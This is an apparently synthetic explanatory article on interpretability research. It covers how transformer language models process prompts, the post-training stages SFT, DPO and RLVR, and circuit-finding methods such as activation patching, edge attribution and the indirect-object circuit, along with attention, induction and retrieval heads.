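# Which circuits a prompt activates in a language model, and whether post-training changes them

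## What happens between prompt and answer, and what post-training is

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers first train it on trillions of words of ordinary text to produce a base model. A base model continues documents well but is a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of an answer. Post-training is all the training after that. It turns the base model into a system that answers questions, declines some requests and, in many newer models, writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

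Interpretability research studies what happens inside such networks, and much of it looks for circuits, sets of components and connections that together cause a behaviour, such as recalling a fact or refusing a request. Post-training normally changes a model's numerical weights but not its architecture. A base model and its assistant version therefore have the same components in the same places, so a researcher can find a circuit in one and check the same place in the other. Researchers disagree about how much change to expect there, and the disagreement depends on details of how a network processes a prompt.

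### From text to scores

A tokenizer splits the prompt "The opposite of hot is" into five tokens, one per word (rarer words take several). The network then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding. In OLMo 2 7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, by Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) of the Allen Institute for AI, describes this open model, which has seven billion parameters.

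Each of the five positions now has one vector, and 32 layers update these vectors in turn. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them deletes it.

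A layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP. The heads move information between positions. OLMo 2 7B has 32 of them in each layer, so 1,024 in all. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, one head adds this to the stream at position *i*:

$$\text{head}(i)=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

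Here *x* is the residual stream vector at a position, the four *W*s are weight matrices that training has fixed, and *d_h* is the head's internal width, 128 in OLMo 2 7B. The right-hand formula computes the attention pattern, which determines the positions the head draws from. It turns the vector at the current position into a "query" and the vector at each available position into a "key", then scores each query-key pair by their dot product. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and these weights are the attention pattern. The left-hand formula computes what the head copies from those positions. It passes the vector at each position through the value and output matrices and adds up the results, weighted by the attention pattern.

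Suppose that at "is", the last position, a head scores the five tokens 0, 1, 0, 3 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.04, 0.11, 0.04, 0.78 and 0.04, so the head copies mostly from "hot". The value-output product alone determines whether it copies the word's spelling, its part of speech or the fact that it names a temperature. (This example doesn't show how a real model finds antonyms, because a real model spreads the work over many heads.) Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing which tokens to copy from and choosing what to copy are separable operations. Training could therefore change which tokens a head attends to without changing what it copies, or the reverse.

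The weight matrices stay the same from prompt to prompt, but the network computes each head's attention pattern anew from the vectors that reach it. So a head can attend to different tokens after training even if its own four matrices haven't changed, because an earlier layer now sends it different vectors.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes after the heads and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe an interpretation in which the first matrix holds pattern detectors and the second holds what to add to the stream when a pattern is present. In the example, heads might bring "opposite" and "hot" together at the last position, and an MLP there might respond to the combination by adding a vector that favours "cold".

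After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program that runs the model then picks either the most probable token ("greedy" decoding) or a random one according to the probabilities. Because every component only adds to the stream, the logit for "cold" is, apart from a rescaling step, the sum of the contributions from each component, such as a head or an MLP. The sum includes only direct contributions, so a head that matters because a later head uses its output may add almost nothing to it.

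### Why the prompt comes first

The sum in the head formula includes only positions up to *i*, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Because of this restriction, called causal masking, the vectors at "hot" are the same in every layer whether the text continues with "is" or "air balloons".

As a result, only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and an instruction can affect how the network processes a text only if it comes before the text. A later instruction cannot change the vectors at the text's positions. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, uses this to trace judgments about a passage. Information from the passage reaches the answer only through the positions after it, either by way of the question's tokens or directly to the last position.

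Masking also lets the software store and reuse its work. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of how companies serve these models, describes two phases in a request. During prefill, the network processes the prompt, usually many tokens in parallel, and saves the key and value vectors of every head at every position. This store, called the KV cache, holds 262,144 numbers per token in OLMo 2 7B. During decoding, the network produces the answer one token at a time, reading from the cache for each one. Some services share one stored copy among users whose prompts begin with the same words, which works only because later tokens can't change the vectors already stored.

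So "before a response is chosen" means everything the network computes at the prompt positions, through all the layers, up to the logits at the last position. That position is a borderline case, because its final layers both finish processing the prompt and score the first answer token. Experimenters often take their measurements there. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, a study of multiple-choice questions, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) read the model's answer from the logits of the option letters at the last prompt token, without generating any text. In the five assistant models and the mid-sized training checkpoints they checked, this agreed with the answer from greedy decoding on 94% to 100% of prompts. It agreed less often for base models.

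Once the program has picked "cold", that token goes through the same embedding, 32 layers and heads that processed the prompt, and the heads now read from the cached prompt as well. The logits at its position score the candidates for the second answer token, and the process repeats for each later token. The model has no separate components for answering. A model that reasons for several thousand tokens does most of its processing after the first answer token is picked, and by then much of what its heads read is its own output.

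### Three stages of post-training

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete post-training recipe with three training stages, published when companies kept most of theirs private. OLMo 2 follows this recipe.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model trains on example prompts with good answers. Tülu 3 used about 939,000 of these examples, some from people and many from stronger models. The task is still to predict the next token, but the text is different.

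Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a prompt *x* with preferred answer *y_c* and rejected answer *y_r*, training maximises

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

where π is the probability the model gives an answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, β sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the preferred answer should gain probability relative to the rejected one, measured from where the model started. Tülu 3 uses a variant that corrects for the length of the answers.

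In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers instead of learning from example answers. A program checks each one and gives a fixed reward if it is correct (10 in Tülu 3) and zero if it is wrong. A penalty grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those of the starting checkpoint. Lambert and colleagues used about 30,000 prompts from mathematics and from instructions that a program can verify, such as a request to write exactly three paragraphs.

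The stages affect behaviour differently. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 76.2 after SFT, 84.3 after DPO and 87.6 after RLVR. Its average score on safety tests fell over the same stages, from 93.1 to 87.2 to 85.5. Anyone explaining what "post-training" did to a model therefore has to say which stage they mean.

Each stage can update every weight in the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 correction has one sixty-fourth as many trainable numbers. Researchers often use LoRA to train one narrow behavior into a model and study it. A low-rank change can still have its effect anywhere in the network, because the corrections are usually added to every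 layer.

Post-training also introduces the chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. The model predicts the first answer token from the last position in the prompt, which has access to everything before it. In a chat prompt, that position normally holds a template token, not something the user wrote. Gupta and colleagues found that four of the six base models they tested answered few questions correctly in chat format, though these models could handle the same questions as plain text. A researcher who compares a base model with its post-trained version only in chat format may therefore be measuring how unfamiliar the template is to the base model.

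### Checkpoints from every stage

Most developers release at most the base model and the finished assistant. Comparing the two shows the total effect of post-training, but not which stage produced it. Open projects also publish checkpoints from the stages in between. Tülu 3 does this for its models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to users' dialects, lists several other series that researchers can download.

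| Series | Base model | Checkpoints after | Sizes (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 8, 70, 405 |
| OLMo 2 | its own | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 1, 7, 13, 32 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | its own | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 7, 32 |
| Zephyr | Mistral 7B | SFT, DPO | 7 |

In each series, every checkpoint is trained from the previous one, which is why Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) chose OLMo 2 for *Patches of Nonlinearity*, their study of how models process instructions. Tülu 3 can also be compared with Meta's own assistant, because both were trained from the Llama 3.1 base model. Olmo 3 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) includes an "RL-Zero" line that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which separates the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of SFT and DPO.

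These series have two weaknesses as experiments. First, the same stage can change one model much more than another. By Gupta and colleagues' measure, the RLVR stage changed the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model 45 times less than those of the 8-billion one, so an unchanged circuit in the larger model may be weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning. Second, the base models can already have been trained on instruction data. OLMo 2's pretraining ends with a phase whose data include 17 billion tokens of instructions and answers, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the corresponding phase of Olmo 3. An instruction-following circuit found in such a base model could therefore come partly from that data.

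### Where a change could sit

All three training objectives are defined only in terms of the probabilities of output tokens. They don't specify what should happen inside the network, such as in its attention patterns, or which weights should change. Training adjusts whichever weights would improve the objective, and these are in every layer, including the early ones that process the prompt before any word gets a score.

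In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used LoRA to give models narrow habits. They then had the unmodified model write its answer from the fine-tuned model's stored representation of the prompt (its KV cache), and the other way round. A habit of always replying in German largely transferred with the cache. The ability to extract records in a fixed data format did not, and seemed to depend on using the fine-tuned weights while writing the answer. The unmodified models had already been instruction-tuned, so the result concerns small additions to an assistant, not the step from base model to assistant. For that larger step, the question is also whether post-training changes how the network processes the prompt or only the scores it gives to words at the end.

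## What it means for a circuit to be active on a prompt

Every component of a language model computes something on every prompt. For example, GPT-2 small, which researchers often study because it is small, has 144 attention heads. On any sentence, every head produces an attention pattern and adds a vector to the residual stream, even if it makes no difference to the predicted next word. So a circuit can't count as "active" just because its components are running.

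*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the connections between them. Other researchers use features as the nodes. A circuit is a part of the graph that is responsible for some behaviour, and the main difficulty is defining "responsible".

### Responding, carrying information and causing

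A model should complete the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A component of the model responds to this prompt if its output differs from its output on other prompts, and almost every component does. A component carries information about the prompt if a researcher can recover some fact about the prompt, such as its language, from the component's output. It causes the answer if changing its output changes the answer.

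These claims are easy to confuse, but a component is part of a circuit only if the causal claim is true of it, and testing that claim requires an intervention. For example, a head might attend strongly to "Colosseum", and it might be possible to identify perfectly from the head's output that the text is in English, yet the model might answer "Rome" just as confidently without that head.

A causal claim about a component needs a contrasting prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" identifies components that process the landmark. Comparing it with "Il Colosseo è dentro" identifies components that track the language, which may have nothing to do with recalling the city. Neither comparison would identify a component that favours place names in general, because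 all three prompts call for a place.

### Activation patching

Wang and colleagues studied a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". To find out which components matter, a researcher needs a second prompt that differs in some chosen respect, for example the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". The original is the clean prompt and the altered one is the corrupted prompt. Activation patching then goes as follows:

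1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the answer has moved towards the clean answer.
4. Repeat for each component.

This version, called denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising instead puts a corrupted output into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary.

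The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends it because it controls for effects that aren't of interest. If a head raises both names by two points, perhaps because it signals that a name comes next, the logit of "Mary" goes up but the difference stays the same. Writing LD for the logit difference, the fraction of the behaviour that a patch recovers is

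$$R=\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose that on the clean prompt "Mary" scores 15 and "John" 12, a difference of 3. On the corrupted prompt the scores are swapped, so the difference is −3. Patching one head's clean output into the corrupted run gives 13 for "Mary" and 14.5 for "John", a difference of −1.5. Patching the head therefore recovers 1.5 points of the 6-point gap between the two runs, or 25%.

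Suppose that noising the same head lowers the clean difference only from 3 to 2.7, a loss of 5%. The two results are consistent if a second head can do the same job, because denoising either head then helps to restore the answer, while noising one leaves the other to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate. In an AND gate, where two heads must both work, noising either head breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one of them restores nothing.

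Denoising can also overstate a late component's role. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that uses one head and one later neuron to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron responds to the combination. Patching the neuron alone restores "Prize" on a prompt of random words, because the neuron's saved value already includes the effect of the head's copying.

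The same fraction can measure a whole circuit if the researcher lets the circuit's edges respond to the clean prompt and holds all other edges at their corrupted values. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) calls this fraction faithfulness. A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour.

### Ablation, paths and edges

Ablation needs no second prompt. The simplest kind sets a component's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the average output. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference sentences had the same templates but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Averaging over these removes the information about which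 name a head is passing on but keeps the information that it is a name.

If ablating a circuit lowers a model's accuracy on a task, the circuit matters for that task, but perhaps only because the model needs it for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests for this by also ablating the circuits of other tasks. If ablating those lowers accuracy on the task as much as ablating the task's own circuit does, that circuit is not specific to the task.

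Patching or ablating a head changes the input to everything after it, so neither shows which later component made use of the head. Path patching isolates one connection, from a "sender" head to a "receiver", which can be another head's query, key or value, or the final logits. In the procedure of Wang and colleagues, the researcher:

1. runs the model on the original and altered prompts and saves all activations;
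2. runs the original prompt again with the sender set to its altered output and every other head frozen at its original output;
3. records what the receiver would compute in this run;
4. runs the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value, and measures the logit difference.

Because the other heads are frozen in step 2, the sender can reach the receiver only directly or through MLPs.

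Testing every connection this way is slow. Activation patching takes one run of the model per prompt and component, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out, so 1,000 prompts and 10,000 edges would take ten million runs. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

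$$\text{score}(u\to v)=\left(a_u^{\text{corrupted}}-a_u^{\text{clean}}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial\,\text{LD}}{\partial\,\text{input}_v}$$

The first factor is how much *u*'s output differs between the two prompts, and the second is how sensitive the logit difference is to *v*'s input on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for every edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) keeps the *k* edges with the highest absolute scores as the circuit.

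The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes linearly with an edge's value, and it can be badly wrong when the relationship isn't linear. Suppose an edge's value rises from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 2 on the clean one, and the logit difference rises by the same amount until the value reaches 1, then stays flat. Patching the edge would change the logit difference by 1, but the gradient at the clean prompt is zero, so the edge gets a score of zero. A common variant, EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. If the edge's value rises evenly across the steps, the average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the total change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. Wu and colleagues prove that even this variant can rank edges in the wrong order, and propose a correction that weights each gradient by how much the edge's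 value changed at that step.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits and found 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, with both layers and heads numbered from zero.

| Group | Heads | Position | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
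| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went", the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
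| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Mostly take effect when the name movers are missing |

In effect, the circuit finds the repeated name and copies the other one. The previous token heads leave a record at "went" that lets the induction heads find that token. At the second "John", the duplicate token and induction heads signal that the name has occurred before and where it occurred. The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the final "to", where it changes the queries of the name movers so that they attend less to "John". The name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary" and copy it to the output.

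Both attention patterns and experiments that change the heads' outputs support these roles. To test the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from sentences where the two names had swapped roles. The correct name's logit had been 3.55 higher than the wrong name's on average, and after the replacement it was 3.16 lower. By varying the position and identity of the names separately, they also found that the heads' outputs mainly encode the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser extent, its identity.

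Over 100,000 examples, the full model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Mean-ablating the attention heads outside the 26-head circuit lowered the difference by 0.46, so 87% of it remained. (This percentage uses zero as its baseline, while the formula above uses the corrupted prompt.) The MLPs were left intact, and when Wang and colleagues removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% is therefore the combined effect of the heads and the MLPs.

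A version of the circuit with half as many heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so a close match doesn't single out this circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether both got worse by similar amounts. They did when the heads were chosen at random or removed as whole groups. But a search for the worst cases found selections where the two differed by up to 3.09, which is most of the original logit difference. Evidently, parts of the model outside the circuit's 26 heads can also contribute to its performance on the task.

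### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they simultaneously removed all three name movers, the heads that copy the answer to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads in the last layers, which had contributed little before, now did most of the copying.

Any definition of "active" that relies on removing a component and seeing what breaks makes the name movers seem hardly to matter, because the backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. Yet on an undamaged run, the name movers contribute more to the answer than any other heads. Path patching found them because it freezes the other heads, so the backups can't respond. Four of the eight backup heads already attend and copy much as name movers do on an undamaged run, so they respond to the prompt and carry the right information, but they have little effect on the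 output.

Models other than GPT-2 small also compensate for removed components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another layer's effect grew to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda put that compensation at about 70% of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of removing single heads in the open model Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of text. Many heads in the later layers had backups, but removing one of these heads usually still caused a small, noticeable change in the logits. Backups therefore make a component look less important than it is, but they usually don't hide its effect completely.

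We can therefore call a circuit active on a prompt if its components contribute to the output in an ordinary run on that prompt, and use interventions as evidence of that contribution. By this definition, the backup heads are mostly inactive, even though the model can use them. The distinction between usable and active heads matters for fine-tuning because a head that looks new in a fine-tuned model may have been a backup in the original.

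### Different prompts, different circuits

The definition refers to a single prompt, while most circuit studies refer to a task. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) defends the usual assumption connecting the two, that circuits are stable structures in the weights and that the same components identify the indirect object for "Mary and John" as for "Alice and Bob". But changing the names is a mild test. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates and both orders of the names, but they averaged over them, so we can't tell from their circuit whether the wording matters.

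Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. It starts from the components that directly raise the logit of the correct answer. For each attention head among them, it asks why the head attended where it did:

1. It splits the head's query-key matrix into separate directions (by singular value decomposition), each of which can carry one kind of signal.
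2. It splits the residual stream into what each earlier component wrote along each direction. Every pair of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. It scores the candidates by their contribution to the attention weight, taking into account that all the positions compete in the softmax.
4. It removes the highest-scoring candidates one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates count as the cause of the attention.
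5. It repeats the process for the heads that wrote those signals, back to the first layers.

The removals take place in the attention formula, without rerunning the rest of the model, so a trace is weaker evidence about the final answer than a patching experiment. Franco and colleagues did check some of the signals by intervening on them, which changed task performance more than intervening on random signals did.

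They built 3,000 prompts from the 15 templates, with 100 examples for each template and name order, and traced the ones that each of three models answered correctly. They compared the traces by Jaccard distance, which is 0 for two circuits with identical parts and 1 for two with none in common. They found no single circuit for the task in any of the models. The traces fell into a few clusters, and what determined them depended on the model.

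| Model | Average components per trace | Main basis of the clusters | Average distance within one template (all prompts = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92 | order of the names | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-160M | 80 | template | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 94 | no clear basis | 0.94 to 0.99 |

The clusters are loose, as the last column shows. Two prompts with the same template have circuits only somewhat more alike than those of two random prompts, and hardly more alike in Gemma, Google's two-billion-parameter model. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for two prompts with the same name order are just 2% to 4% closer than average. The comparison is also strict, since it counts a part as shared only if the same two components communicate along the same direction. When Franco and colleagues compared just the lists of heads and MLPs, the circuits for different templates looked more similar,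 so much of the variation is in what the heads send each other.

For example, head 9.9, the name mover, takes part whether the answer is the first name in the sentence ("When Mary and John went...") or the second ("When John and Mary went..."), but different signals guide its attention in each case. When the answer comes second, four earlier heads mark that name with a signal labelled "second item in parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to the marked name. When the answer comes first, the head relies on more general signals about repeated structure. A language model wrote these labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their label fitted. A revised version of *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports a similar pattern in sentences in four languages. The models reuse the same components but often send language-specific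 signals between them.

Other methods also find that circuits depend on the prompt. Wu and colleagues traced circuits in GPT-2 small for 1,000 sentences that test subject-verb agreement. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on one variant of a task was faithful on another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

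But two circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one kind of input also works on another. Circuits transferred well between inputs that differed in how common their words were, with scores of 0.81 to 0.99. For comparison, the study includes a model trained to solve a task by two routes. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model looks up the answer in the prompt or recalls a memorised one. Circuits for the same route shared 79% of their edges. Circuits for different routes shared 21%, not much more than the 14% expected from their size alone, and they transferred worse. Failure to transfer is better evidence of a different mechanism than low overlap is. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* supports this, since circuits that transferred in neither direction still had a median overlap of 0.45,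 against 0.54 for circuits that transferred in both.

### The circuit for a task is an average

The circuit researchers report for a task is usually an average over prompts. With edge attribution, they average each edge's score over all the prompts and keep the edges whose averages are furthest from zero. Suppose head A has an effect of 2 on half the prompts and none on the rest, while head B has an effect of 2 only on the other half. Both average 1, so the circuit includes both heads, though no prompt uses both. An edge with an effect of 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the rest averages zero and is left out, though it matters on every prompt.

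The same problem affects any comparison of two models. Suppose a fine-tuned model uses head A on 80% of the same prompts and head B on 20%. The averages become 1.6 and 0.4, so a cut-off of 0.5 removes head B from the circuit. The two models' circuits then look different, although both heads work exactly as before and only the frequency with which the model uses each has changed.

Some of the difference between two models' circuits may come from the prompts used to find them. Wu and colleagues confirm that EAP-IG can return noticeably different circuits for the same model when it is run on a new sample of the same kind of prompt. The overlap between a base model's circuit and its assistant's is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing the overlap between circuits found for one model on different samples. The prompts also have to match across models, because a chat template changes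 the wording. A base model tested on plain text and an assistant tested in chat format could show different circuits even if their weights were identical.

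## Attention patterns: where heads look and what they carry

A head's attention pattern over a whole prompt is a table of weights, with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it can read from. Researchers often draw the table as an attention map, a picture in which larger weights are brighter. In the earlier example, "The opposite of hot is", the row for "is" has a bright spot at "hot", where the weight is 0.78. The map doesn't show what the head copied from "hot" or why it attended to "hot" and not to another word, so on its own it doesn't explain why the model says "cold".

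### What an attention map leaves out

An attention head multiplies each token's attention weight by a vector computed from that token, so a token with a large weight still adds little to the head's output if its vector is small. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed this in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. BERT's heads put large weights on a separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the vectors they read from it are small.

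The direction of the vector matters too. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define the share of an attention output that comes from token *j* as

$$c_{ij}=a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(v_j,o_i)$$

where *a* is the attention weight, *v_j* is what the head reads from token *j* (after the value and output matrices), and *o_i* is the total output at position *i*. The shares add up to one, but some can be negative. Suppose the vectors are single numbers. A head puts a weight of 0.8 on the first token, whose value is −0.5, and 0.2 on "hot", whose value is 5. The products are −0.4 and 1, so the output is 0.6. The share of "hot" is 167% and that of the first token is −67%, even though the first token gets four times the attention.

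In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone explained only 5.5% of the variance in tokens' shares of a layer's output. The figure rose to 45% when Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded the first token, and to 83% when they also took direction into account. They then deleted the tokens that each measure ranked highest and recorded how much worse four models predicted text. The shares identified the important tokens best, and raw attention weights did worst. However, a token with a large share may still have little effect on the answer, because later layers may not use that layer's output.

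### Previous token and induction heads

Some kinds of attention head appear in many models. The best understood are a pair that work together to continue repeated sequences. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, they raise the probability of "Sally".

This takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A have no information in common at first. Nothing at "Sally" records that "Aunt" came before it until a head puts that information there. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe the mechanism in terms of features, which makes it easy to follow:

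1. At "Sally", a previous token head in an early layer attends one position back, to "Aunt".
2. The head's value and output matrices turn the feature "Aunt" into a separate feature, "the previous token was Aunt", and the head adds this to the residual stream at "Sally".
3. At the second "Aunt", an induction head in a later layer builds its query from the feature "Aunt". Its query and key matrices give a high score to any key that contains "the previous token was Aunt".
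4. "Sally" has such a key, so softmax puts most of the weight there.
5. The induction head's value and output matrices turn "Sally" into "say Sally", which raises the logit of "Sally".

The mechanism works for any A and B, so researchers can look for it with random tokens, which rules out memorised phrases. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens and add up the attention from each token *r'_i* in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first:

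$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i\to r_{i+1}}$$

They then rescale the sum to lie between 0 and 1. The score measures only where a head attends, so a head could get a perfect score without copying anything. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition, which also requires the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training. Induction heads formed early, at the same time as the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text without a change to the weights. The researchers proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. They described their evidence as causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones.

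Yin and Steinhardt gave each of 12 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, ten solved examples of a task and then a new case. Accuracy depended mostly on function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task, such as "give the opposite". Some heads are both function-vector heads and induction heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place and removed induction heads from models above a billion parameters, accuracy fell about as much as when they removed random heads.

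The two studies don't really contradict each other, because they measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, except in the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split. Induction heads also matter for literal repetition. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found that some induction heads copy single tokens and others copy whole words or concepts. Without the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

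Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, before their scores on the induction test fell. This happened in pretraining, so it isn't evidence about post-training, but it shows that a head's function can change. A researcher who finds the same head important before and after post-training still has to check what it does at each checkpoint.

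The way a head is removed also affects which heads appear important. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of zeroing single heads in a model with 144 of them. One zeroes the head before the layer's output projection, and the other does not account for that projection. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

### Retrieval heads

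To answer a question about a long document, a model must find the relevant passage, which may not repeat the words of the question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that do this in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head retrieves a token if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token the model is writing. Its retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens it retrieves.

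In models from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered it much less. The models left out part of the needle when a few heads were masked and made up a fluent answer when more were masked.

Wu and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained further, including two chat models. The retrieval scores of heads in a base model and its variants had a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 for models from different families. So retrieval heads are largely in place before post-training. But the score only covers where heads attend and which words the model outputs, not what the heads pass on or what draws them to the needle. Further training can also add retrieval heads. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context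 Retrieval* (2026), continued pretraining raised the average number in a group of 0.6-billion-parameter models from four to seven, and all the original ones remained.

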